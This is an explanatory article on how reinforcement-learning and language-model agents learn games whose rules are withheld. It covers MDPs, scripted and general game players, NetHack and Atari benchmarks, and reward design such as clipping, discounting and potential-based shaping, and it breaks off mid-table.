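# How agents learn games whose rules they are not told

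## What it means to learn a game without its rules

In artificial intelligence, learning a game without its rules means that a program has to find out how the game works, and sometimes what the player should achieve, by acting and observing the results. Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from the consequences of their actions. Games suit this research because researchers can run them millions of times, restart them at will and count the wins.

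Traditional chess programs did not have to learn the rules of chess, because their programmers wrote them in. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a neural network trained on seven Atari video games from little more than the screen image and the score. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, a program that learns its own predictor of a game and plans with it. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a benchmark of turn-based grid games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player in each of these three works starts without knowledge of the game, but the information withheld from it differs.

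### Agent and environment

The agent is the program that chooses actions. The environment is the game itself, which receives each action and returns an observation and a reward. An observation is what the agent receives as input at one step, such as a screen image, a coloured grid or a line of text. A reward is a number that the agent is trained to accumulate. In a video game the reward is often the change in score; in chess it can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on its observations so far, and the value of a situation is the agent's estimate of the total future reward expected from it.

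In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat whatever an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, however well the agent understands it. An agent may know everything about how its environment works and still have a hard problem, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which was given the complete rules of chess and still took 44 million games against itself to train. Finding the rules and learning to play well are separate tasks, and a player who isn't told the rules faces both.

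### A game with a key and a door

A very small game shows the difficulty. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The player starts in cell 1, with a key in cell 0 and a door in cell 4. Of the three unlabeled buttons, A moves the player one cell left, B moves the player one cell right, and C does nothing. The player picks up the key by entering cell 0. The door blocks a player without the key, and entering it with the key ends the level.

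The shortest solution takes five presses: A once to fetch the key, then B four times. It is the only one of the 243 possible five-press sequences that wins.

The game appears on the screen as a row of five coloured squares. The player is blue, the key is yellow, the door is red, and empty squares are black. Once the player has the key, the yellow square disappears.

### The same game in symbols

The standard description of such a game is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions A(s) for each state s, the dynamics and a reward function. A state has to contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In the key-and-door game that means the player's cell and whether the player holds the key. The dynamics are a function

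p(s′ | s, a),

the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In this game every such probability is 0 or 1. The reward function R(s, a) gives the expected reward for that action in that state.

The agent's aim is a large return, which is the sum of rewards from the present step t onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. The value of a state under that policy is the expected return starting from that state, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π].

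Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for entering the door with the key and 0 for every other action, and let γ be 0.9. A player who takes the shortest route gets the reward of 1 on the fifth action, so the starting state has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The table below lists all the dynamics except those of button C, which never changes the state.

| State | Button A | Button B | Value under the best policy |
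|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1, no key (start) | Cell 0, key | Cell 2, no key | 0.66 |
| Cell 2, no key | Cell 1, no key | Cell 3, no key | 0.59 |
| Cell 3, no key | Cell 2, no key | No change | 0.53 |
| Cell 0, key | No change | Cell 1, key | 0.73 |
| Cell 1, key | Cell 0, key | Cell 2, key | 0.81 |
| Cell 2, key | Cell 1, key | Cell 3, key | 0.90 |
| Cell 3, key | Cell 2, key | Level ends | 1.00 |

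Anyone who knows the dynamics and the reward can compute the last column without playing the game. More generally, Murphy (2024) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods can calculate the best policy when the model is known and the set of states is small enough, and that learning becomes necessary because the model is typically unknown.

Many games also hide part of their state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, allows for this by adding a set of observations and an observation function. In *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022), that function takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over what the agent may see. Different states can then look alike. If the screen of the key-and-door game showed only the player's cell and its two neighbours, a player in cell 2 would see black, blue, black with or without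 the key, even though the right button is A in one case and B in the other.

When one observation doesn't show the full state of a game, the usual remedy is to give the agent some of the game's history. Mnih and colleagues define the state as the whole sequence of images and actions so far, though in practice they feed their network the last four frames. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly. A single board doesn't show whether a position has occurred three times or fifty moves have passed without progress, either of which can end the game in a draw.

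Unknown rules fit into the same framework. Murphy describes treating the unknown parameters of a game as a hidden part of its state. The rules are then another thing the player can't see on the screen, and every observation is evidence about them. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a reinforcement learner starts out knowing only the set of possible states and the set of possible actions, not the dynamics or the reward function. The player of an unfamiliar video game starts with even less, because it gets only pictures and no list of states.

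### Five parts of the rules

"The rules" of a game are really several pieces of information, and a designer can supply or withhold each of them separately:

- What the observations mean. In the example, blue is the player, yellow is a key and red is a door.
- Which actions are legal. All three buttons work as inputs in every state of the example. A list of buttons says nothing about their effects, which belong to the dynamics.
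- The dynamics: how the state changes after each action, including the fact that the door blocks a player without the key.
- When the game ends.
- What counts as winning, or the win condition. It needs a place of its own because a game can also end in defeat.

How a program gets a piece of information also matters. A program with a built-in rule can apply it to any position, including ones it is only considering, so it can look ahead from its first move. The environment may instead report a fact when it becomes true, for instance by sending a signal when the game is over, but the program can use such a report only to learn from games already under way.

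| Player | Meaning of observations | Legal actions | Dynamics | End of the game | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted chess program, such as Stockfish | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| AlphaZero | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in | Built in |
| Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues | Withheld; it gets pixels | List of valid actions | Withheld | Reported | Withheld; it gets score changes as reward |
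| MuZero at board games | Mostly built in | Reported for the current position only | Withheld | Reported | Reported as a final reward |
| MuZero at Atari games | Withheld; it gets pixels | List of actions | Withheld | Reported | Withheld; it gets score changes as reward |
| ARC-AGI-3 player | Withheld; it gets a grid of colours | List of available actions | Withheld | Reported | Reported only once it has happened |

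AlphaZero and the scripted program have identical entries. When Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as learning from a blank slate, they are referring to strategy. The version of Stockfish they tested uses features designed by people, such as king safety and pawn structure, along with an opening book and a database of solved endgames. AlphaZero has none of these, but it does have an exact simulator of the game, which it uses to work out the position after any sequence of moves, recognise when the game has ended and score the result.

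MuZero has no simulator of its games. DeepMind's announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), describes a program that masters them "without needing to be told the rules". This is accurate for the dynamics, but in board games MuZero gets real help with the rest. Its input follows AlphaZero's encoding, which has a separate layer for each type of piece, so it does not have to discover that two knights are the same sort of thing. The environment also supplies the legal moves at the current position, and the program rules out all others. MuZero works without that filter only inside its search, when it looks ahead from that position. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this causes no trouble because the network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

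An Atari agent has more to learn about what it sees, because the pixels aren't labeled to show which ones it controls. But in games where points come often, it regularly gets information about the goal. Mnih and colleagues report that their network learned only from the video, the reward, a signal at the end of the game and the set of possible actions.

ARC-AGI-3 gives no running score. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models on the official leaderboard receive a short prompt that includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The player must discover what winning consists of. According to ARC Prize's interface documentation, though, each frame comes with a list of the available actions, which have names such as ACTION1. ARC Prize's *Actions* loosely associates ACTION1 with "up" but warns that its effect varies by game. The interface also reports whether the game is still in progress,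 won or lost, and how many levels the player has completed. An agent could treat a rise in that count as a sparse reward, one that is zero at almost every step.

These players cannot be ranked on a single scale of how much they are told. When MuZero plays chess, it is given a readable board but not the dynamics. The Atari agent has no readable board, but it may see its score change every few seconds. Saying that a system learned a game without the rules therefore means little unless we know which of the five parts it lacked.

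### The first presses

A newcomer to the key-and-door game who knows only the three buttons sees five squares colored yellow, blue, black, black and red, none of them marked as the player.

Suppose the newcomer presses C first and the screen stays the same. C may do nothing, it may work only in some other place, or it may have changed something the screen does not show. The newcomer does learn that nothing on the screen moved by itself during that turn.

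The newcomer then presses B, and the blue square moves one cell to the right. The obvious explanation is that blue is the player and B means right, but blue might instead move every second turn whatever anyone presses. The newcomer presses B again and blue moves to cell 3, which counts against the second explanation.

A third press of B changes nothing, because the player is standing at the door without the key. The screen looks exactly as it would if red were a wall. This press also weakens the earlier conclusion that C never does anything. That conclusion was based on one press of C with no visible effect, which is poor evidence now that B has had such a press too.

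The newcomer presses A three times. Blue moves to cells 2, 1 and 0, and on the third press the yellow square vanishes. Blue may have collected it, may have destroyed it or may just be covering it. The newcomer presses B once, and blue moves off and leaves a black square, which rules out the last possibility. Nothing on the screen links the missing yellow square to the red one. The newcomer can find the link only by walking back and pushing against red again, although the one earlier attempt failed. The rule "red blocks the way" fit everything the newcomer had seen, but it was incomplete.

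The newcomer presses B three more times and goes through the door, having used eleven actions where five would have been enough. The extra six were used to find out how the game works. A win on its own is weak evidence that a player has found the rules, because a luckier player could press A and then B four times, winning in five actions without discovering that the door can be locked.

How much a player learns from pressing a button depends on what the player already assumes. Someone who knew that the buttons meant left, right and nothing in some unknown order would have six possible orders to consider, and two presses from the starting cell would always be enough to identify the right one. The newcomer has no such list, so cannot count the possibilities that remain.

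Even the final press is ambiguous. A new screen replaces the row of squares. If a reward of 1 comes with it, the newcomer has a reason to do the same again, but without a reward or message, the new screen could just as well be a restart after a defeat.

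## Players written by hand and what they must be told

A scripted player is a program whose behaviour people write by hand, using what they know about the game. For the key-and-door game, two lines are enough:

1. If the screen shows a yellow square, press A.
2. Otherwise, press B.

This program presses A once and B four times, which is the shortest solution. Neither line refers to a key, a door or winning, but the program's author had to know about all three, and also that the key is to the left and that A moves left. The program can be shorter than the rules of the game because its author has already worked out what to do.

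### Rules, state machines and trees

The two lines are condition-action rules. At every step the program checks the conditions in order and carries out the action for the first one that is true. It has no memory, so it always presses the same button when it sees the same screen.

A finite-state machine adds a simple memory. The program is always in one of a fixed set of modes, each with its own behaviour, and certain events switch it from one mode to another. In the key-and-door game, the program could press A in a "fetch" mode until a yellow square disappears, then switch to a "leave" mode and press B until the level ends.

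Programmers have long used state machines to control characters in video games. A guard that can patrol, chase and flee has up to six switches between its modes. With ten modes there are up to 90, and anyone who adds an eleventh has to consider how it connects to the other ten. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) reports that game programmers found state machines hard to extend and reuse. The games industry developed behaviour trees as a more modular alternative.

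A behaviour tree has actions and checks at the ends of its branches. The program repeatedly runs through the tree from the root, and each node reports success, failure or "running" to the node above it. A sequence node moves on to its next branch only when the current one succeeds, and a fallback node moves on only when the current one fails. The tree for the key-and-door game could be a sequence of two branches. "Get the key" reports success if the screen shows no yellow, and otherwise presses A and reports that it is running. "Go to the door" presses B. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) points out that a module in such a tree only has to determine whether it succeeded, so a programmer can replace one branch without changing the rest.

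Iovino, Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines*, controlled a robot with a behavior tree and with a finite state machine. The robot behaved the same way under both, but the tree was easier to maintain as the task became more complex. Using a behavior tree saves programmers work, but they still need to understand the task.

### When the door needs two keys

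Suppose the door now needs two keys, and the second key lies in cell 3. The screen starts as yellow, blue, black, yellow, red.

The two-line script presses A and picks up the key in cell 0. There is still a yellow square on the screen, so it presses A again. The player is already at the left edge and doesn't move. The screen stays the same, so the script presses A forever.

The condition in line 1 is still right, because a yellow square still means the player needs a key, but the action is wrong. Pressing A moved the player towards the key only because the old game had a single key, on the left.

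The state machine happens to win this version. It switches to "leave" when the first yellow square disappears, then picks up the second key on its way to the door. But if the second key instead appears in cell 0 after the player has walked away with the first, the results are reversed:

| Version of the game | Two-line script | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| One key | Wins in 5 presses | Wins in 5 presses |
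| Second key in cell 3 | Stuck in cell 0, pressing A | Wins in 5 presses |
| Second key appears in cell 0 after the player leaves | Wins in 7 presses | Stuck in cell 3, pressing B |

Nobody designed either program for two keys, so whether it still works after the change is a matter of luck. But anyone who watches the script fail can find the faulty line and correct it in a minute, for example by making the program move towards the nearest yellow square.

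A learner could recover without that help. Pressing A in cell 0 brings no reward, so an agent that is still learning lowers its estimate of that press's value. If it also tries other buttons from time to time, it will eventually move right, pick up the second key and get the reward for entering the door, which makes it more likely to repeat those actions. Recovery depends on both continued learning and trying other buttons. A trained network that no longer updates its weights can get stuck in cell 0 just as the script does.

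### Deep Blue's hand-written judgement

Chess has far too many positions for anyone to write a rule for each. A traditional chess program instead uses the exact rules to look ahead. It generates the legal moves, the replies to each move, the answers to those replies and so on, until it has to stop. It then scores the positions it has reached with an evaluation function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

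E(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + …

Each feature f measures something about position s, such as king safety, and its weight w sets how much the feature counts. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that it will choose the highest-scoring move on its turns and the opponent will choose the lowest.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (*Deep Blue*, 2001), its evaluation function had over 8,000 features, and the team created and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. Some features were very specific. For example, a rook normally gains little from a file blocked by its own pawn, but if that pawn might be able to capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of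 an open file. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game.

The machine's history also shows how people correct a hand-written player. The version of Deep Blue that lost to Kasparov in 1996 had about 6,400 features, and the team added more in response to particular faults in those games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Benjamin also led the work on an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Automatic tuning played a small part. Using one tool, the team found that the hand-set weights for the pawns sheltering the king were systematically too low, and raised them before the rematch. None of this work would help the machine play a different game.

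### Rules that arrive at run time

General game playing lies between a scripted player and one that has to discover the rules. The programmer writes a single program without knowing which games it will play. Before each match, the program receives the complete rules of a new game in a formal language and has limited time to prepare.

Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) trace the usual language, the Game Description Language or GDL, to the first general game playing competition of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which took place in 2005. A GDL description treats a game state as a list of facts and uses logical rules to say how the facts change. A few lines from a description of the original key-and-door game could look like this:

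```
init(cell(1))
legal(player, b)
next(haskey) <= true(haskey)
next(cell(4)) <= does(player, b) & true(cell(3)) & true(haskey)
terminal <= true(cell(4))
goal(player, 100) <= true(cell(4))
```

The player starts in cell 1 and may press B. A player who has the key keeps it. Pressing B in cell 3 with the key leads to cell 4, where the game ends with the top score of 100. The line about keeping the key is needed because GDL treats anything that the program cannot derive as false. Without that line, the key would vanish after one step.

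Given the full description, the program can compute the legal moves in any state, the state that follows each move, whether the game is over and what the result is worth. It therefore has an exact simulator of the game. The key-and-door game has only eight states, counting the end, so a simple search finds the five-press solution before the first move. If the description changes to require two keys, the same program finds a new solution without anyone editing its code.

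In a large game the program can't search to the end, so it needs an evaluation function like Deep Blue's. It has to build one itself, because its programmer didn't know which game it would play. It gets no help from the names of the facts, and would play the same way if "haskey" were called "p17".

The original GDL can describe only deterministic games in which every player knows the full state, as Thielscher notes in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, which extends the language beyond such games. Even with the extension, a person has to know all the rules and write them down. General game playing moves this work from the person who writes the player to the person who writes the game description.

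### Scripts against networks in NetHack

In 2021 a competition compared hand-written players with trained networks on NetHack, a dungeon game from the 1980s drawn in text characters. The player has to descend about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and carry it back up, which players call ascending. The dungeon is different in every game, and death is permanent.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition in which teams could write a bot by hand, train a network or combine the two. The organisers varied the starting character so that a team couldn't specialise in an easy one such as the Valkyrie. They ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. In the final phase they ran each submission for 4,096 games.

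No agent ascended, and hand-written bots took the top three places overall. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at more than a factor of four. The two figures may differ partly because of how "neural" is defined, since the neural track's winner, RAPH, used a network only for fighting and hand-written code for everything else.

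AutoAscend uses a variant of a behaviour tree. Its exploration strategy gives way to combat when a monster appears, and combat gives way to emergency healing when necessary. In combat, a hand-written function scores 34 possible actions and the bot takes the best. Its rules for food are simple enough to state in full:

- Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until satiated.
- If there are none, eat carried rations when hungry.
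- If fainting, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

Anyone who knows NetHack can read these rules and see what the bot will do. The bot needed no training games to learn them, whereas Kakao Brain's neural entry trained each of its policies for 10 billion steps. But AutoAscend's developers had to know which corpses are safe to eat and how often prayer works, and the hand-written entries often ran to many thousands of lines of code.

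Hambro and colleagues say it was unclear how to give a reinforcement learner human knowledge of the game, for example from the NetHack wiki. The competition therefore partly tested how much that knowledge helps. Piterbarg and colleagues later trained networks on recordings of AutoAscend's play and improved on earlier neural agents, but found that scaling alone did not close the gap with AutoAscend.

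The scores are also an imperfect measure of progress towards winning. A player can win with as few as 12,200 points, while the average winning human game in the organisers' sample scored 6.98 million. Some bots stayed near the top of the dungeon to protect weak characters, which probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation.

### NetHack since the competition

Language models were very poor at NetHack at first. An early table on the *NetHack Learning Environment* page of BALROG, a benchmark of language models on games, gives the best model an average progress of 1.57%, where 100% means ascending.

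*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a complete log of their play that they could search with programs. The agents were scored with BALROG's measure, which converts the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches into the chance that a human player who got that far would go on to win. The best single run scored 25.7%. When an agent could play the same dungeon five times and keep its log, the best result was 40.8%.

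On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended in NetHack on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, calls it the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent, as far as he can determine. He had once expected to need a handcrafted harness, the software that connects a model to the game and keeps its memory, but Astra wrote its own and Kenny wrote no code. He describes the attempt as "open book, including the source", so Astra didn't have to discover the rules by playing.

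Hand-written bots had won earlier versions of NetHack, but with help from loopholes. *LuckyMera* (2023) says BotHack, the first to win, succeeded mostly because of an exploit that no longer works. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins by bots and AI models as narrow, involving lucky dungeons and easier characters. The paper's system, from the software-testing company Antithesis, finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. It combines partial instructions with a search through possible games, so this is a different achievement from winning with one life.

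### Scripts written by AI

Coding agents can now write scripts in place of people. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of a game, an interface to it and an empty file. Each agent could play without limit while writing a program, which then had to play unseen levels without calling a language model. In one of the games, an unpublished dungeon game, average success ranged from 0% for the weakest model to 97.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents with access to the game scored between 10 and 78 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than agents that had to write the program without it. For most models, then, much of what the script needed came from playing.

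An agent playing the strategy game Civilization found a rule in this way. Five newly built settler units had disappeared, and the agent blamed enemy attacks. It twice wrote code to escort the settlers, but neither version helped. It then found a line in the game's log showing that the settlers had disbanded for lack of food. The agent changed its script to require a food surplus before building settlers, replayed the same game and confirmed that a new settler survived. The finished program still won only 2 of its 16 test games, because knowing this one rule wasn't enough to play well.

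These scripts can be as brittle as those written by people. Astra's programs for one-on-one Civilization games won every test under the conditions they were built for, but only 74% of decided games under seven other conditions. Adding a second opponent caused most of the drop. In StarCraft II, programs that Astra developed against the "Elite" computer opponent won at most one of six games against the stronger "Insane" one. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that kept revising their code during play. Four of them, with no game logic written by people, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times before they defeated the game's final boss.

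### What people still specify for learners

Trained players also depend on decisions people make by hand. Kakao Brain's network learned NetHack from scratch, but the team first reorganised the game's controls. In NetHack the same key can apply a tool or select an item from a menu, depending on the situation. The team separated these meanings and limited the network to the actions valid at the time. It also trained special agents for five of the more difficult characters, each with its own adjusted reward. RAPH's designers decided in advance which skills the program would need and when each should take over. They also chose which features of the map and monsters its fighting network received.

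People also designed MuZero's board encoding and built the rules into AlphaZero. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues had neither, but people still chose its goal, which was a higher score.

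## Choosing the reward when there is no rulebook

An agent that doesn't know the rules has to learn from the reward which of its actions were good. In most research, a person decides what the reward is for. In the key-and-door game, a reward of 1 for entering the door with the key is an obvious choice only to someone who already knows how to win.

Most agents trained to play games learn from something the game already tracks, such as points, lives or levels. Some also give themselves rewards, for example for reaching new situations, and some try to infer the goal.

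### Five common rewards

Most Atari agents get the change in score as their reward. Points often arrive within seconds of the action that earned them, so long before a game ends, an agent can learn that it should shoot aliens. But it learns only to do what the game's designers gave points for, which isn't always winning. *Game Integration*, the Farama software foundation's guide to turning old console games into training environments, warns that in some games a player can earn unlimited points by standing in one place and attacking the same enemy every time it reappears.

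Farama considers a single point for beating the game the ideal reward, because an agent can earn it only by winning. It also considers this reward impractical, because existing reinforcement learning algorithms make no progress when a reward is so hard to earn. A player who presses buttons at random has a 1 in 243 chance of solving the key-and-door game in five presses. In a game that required 50 exact presses in a row, random play would practically never succeed. AlphaZero learned chess from results alone, but it played both sides, so every decisive game gave it both a win and a loss to learn from. Even then, the result is one number for a whole game, and the agent has to work out which moves mattered.

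A reward for each completed level comes earlier than a reward for winning the whole game, and it teaches the agent what ends a level. The agent still learns nothing until it completes the first level by accident. It also gets the same reward however badly the level went, even if it finishes with too little health or ammunition to survive the next one.

An agent learns what is dangerous by losing lives. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the standard software for training agents on Atari games, has reported the number of remaining lives since version 0.5.0, according to Farama's *FAQ*. The *Arcade Learning Environment* page in the documentation for Tensorforce, a reinforcement learning library, lists two ways to use a lost life: ending the training episode or giving a penalty. Either can make an agent too cautious. If the episode ends with the first lost life, the agent never finds out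 that the game goes on, so it won't sacrifice a life even when that would bring more points. If the only reward is a penalty for dying, the agent does best by avoiding all danger, even when that keeps it from progressing.

An agent rewarded for every step it survives learns what ends the game, but this reward fails if the game can stay idle. In Breakout, the ball doesn't appear until the player presses FIRE, and Farama notes that the game stays idle for ever if the player does nothing. An agent rewarded 1 per step would have no reason to start playing.

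In the key-and-door game, the same reward of 1 per step would lead the agent to avoid the door, because entering it ends the level. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the five steps of the shortest solution would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, while pressing C forever would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Subtracting 1 per step instead would encourage the agent to hurry, but in a game where the player can die, the agent may then lose the fewest points by dying quickly.

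As Booth, Knox and colleagues describe, the reward that matches a task exactly is often 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Experts usually replace it with a more frequent reward, which they find by trial and error.

### Where an Atari agent's score comes from

The Atari 2600 console outputs a picture and sound but no reward. The score exists only as digits on the screen and bytes in memory. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built ALE on top of an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and added rewards. Each supported game has its own code that finds the current score and checks whether the game has ended. ALE gives the agent the change in score as its reward.

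According to its project description, the Arcade Learning Environment automatically extracts the score and detects the end of the game for more than 100 games. It can do this only because someone has written code for each of those games. Anyone who wants to add another game first has to write a reward function and an end-of-game function for it.

Farama's guide shows how much a person has to find out to do this. The programmer plays through the menus to the first playable moment, saves it as the starting state, and then has to find the score among the console's memory addresses. A score of 2400 on the screen may be stored as 24, or as separate digits in different places. If the programmer assumes the score takes up more bytes than it does, the mistake may not show until a later level, when the game uses the neighbouring byte for something else and the agent suddenly gets an enormous reward.

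Deciding when the game has ended can be just as awkward. Some games end when the lives counter reaches 0 and others when it reaches −1. Farama recommends a simple, reliable condition, such as stopping with one life left, even if it is slightly wrong, rather than one that sometimes stops the game between levels. An agent trained with the simpler condition learns a slightly different game from the one people play.

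ALE can also limit an agent to the buttons that a game needs. Farama's *Environment Specifications* describes these as the actions "judged 'minimal' to play a given game" and asks researchers to report whether they used them, because the restriction can greatly affect performance.

An Atari agent that learns "from the screen and the score" gets part of the rules from a person. Without that help, it would have to discover that some of the changing shapes at the edge of the screen are digits, that the digits form a score, and that a higher score is better.

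A correctly extracted score can still reward the wrong behavior. Bellemare and colleagues describe agents that learned not to play Tennis, because a weak player loses points by playing and does better by keeping the score at zero.

### Making a ghost worth as much as a dot

Scores differ enormously from one Atari game to another. A point in Pong counts as 1, while eating a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. This makes it hard to use the same learning rate for both games, because the learning rate controls how much a neural network adjusts its weights in response to its prediction errors. At a rate that works well for Pong, an error of 1,600 could wreck what the network had already learned. Lowering the rate enough for Ms. Pac-Man could make learning Pong very slow.

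During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. Since Atari scores change by whole numbers, this is the same as clipping each reward to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping kept the errors to a similar size in every game and made it easier to use a single learning rate for all seven games. They used the original scores to evaluate the trained agents.

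Clipping hides how much each event is worth. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot gives 10 points and a cherry 100, as *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes, but an agent with clipped rewards gets 1 for either. It also gets 1 for a ghost worth 1,600 points, so five dots, worth 50 points in total, look five times as good as the ghost. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agent ends up maximising how often it scores rather than how many points it earns.

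*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the real reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, one pin is worth as much as ten, so any policy that hits at least one pin is optimal.

Clipping still works well on Atari overall. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that it makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, but gives a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives tested. It does well because collecting many rewards of any size happens to be a good strategy in many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore regard clipping as knowledge about Atari that people have built into the agent, and point out that it doesn't carry over to other kinds of task.

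Pop-Art keeps the original rewards. It tracks the average and spread of the values the network has to predict, and uses these to rescale the values to a similar range in every game. Whenever the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions stay the same. This removed the need to clip rewards without lowering overall performance.

Pohlen and colleagues instead compress the values with the function

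h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

This turns 10 into about 2.4 and 1,000 into about 40.6, so the numbers are closer together but the larger one still counts for more. The researchers prove that this doesn't change the best policy in games without chance.

### How far ahead the agent looks

People usually choose the discount factor γ as well. In the key-and-door game with γ at 0.9, the newcomer's eleven-press win is worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, at the start, while the five-press solution is worth 0.66. Without discounting, both would be worth 1. Discounting therefore adds a preference for quick wins that isn't in the rules.

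Small differences in γ matter a lot in longer games. The table shows the present value of a reward of 1 that arrives after a delay.

| Delay | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 steps | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 steps | Almost 0 | 0.007 | 0.61 |

As a rule of thumb, an agent with discount factor γ looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. An agent that acts on every fourth frame of a game running at 60 frames per second takes 15 steps per second, so 100 steps is less than seven seconds of play. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards may be several hundred steps apart.

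A low discount factor γ can also change which policy is best. Suppose an agent must choose between 10 points after 5 steps and 100 points after 300 steps. With γ at 0.99, the 10 points are worth 9.5 and the 100 points only 4.9, so the agent takes the smaller reward. With γ at 0.999, the values are about 10 and 74, so the agent waits for the larger one.

Setting γ close to 1 makes learning less stable. Successive situations then have almost the same value, and a network that adjusts its prediction for one tends to also change its prediction for the next. Pohlen and colleagues reached a γ of 0.999 by adding a training term that discourages this side effect. Their agent beat the average human player in 40 of 42 Atari games, but it also used unclipped rewards and recordings of expert play, so the result doesn't show how much the higher discount factor helped.

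*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats reward clipping and discounting as two ways of replacing the real objective with an easier one. Researchers normally judge an Atari agent by its total score, without clipping or discounting, so they train it on a different objective from the one they use to evaluate it. The paper also describes agents that adjust their own discount factor as they learn.

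### Adding hints without changing the goal

When the real reward is sparse, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is known as reward shaping. In the key-and-door game, a designer might want to reward the player for getting the key. The player always finds the key in cell 0, so the simplest way is to give a bonus of 0.5 for entering that cell.

This bonus ruins the game. After fetching the key, the player can step right and left again to collect another 0.5, and repeat this for ever. With γ at 0.9, this is worth

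0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.63.

Fetching the key and going through the door is worth only 0.50 + 0.66 = 1.16, so the best policy under the new reward never opens the door. Any bonus above about 0.15 has the same effect.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that indicates how promising the state is. Whenever the player moves from state s to state s′, the agent gets the extra reward

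F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a game passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on until it ends in sₙ. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of the end state to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). When the game never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the total is again −Φ(s₀). The extra rewards add the same amount to every way of playing from s₀, so the best policy stays the same.

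For the key-and-door game, let the potential be 0.5 in every state where the player holds the key and 0 in all other states, including the final one. The table compares the two kinds of hint along the shortest solution.

| Press | Result | Reward from the game | Bonus for entering cell 0 | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cell 0, key | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
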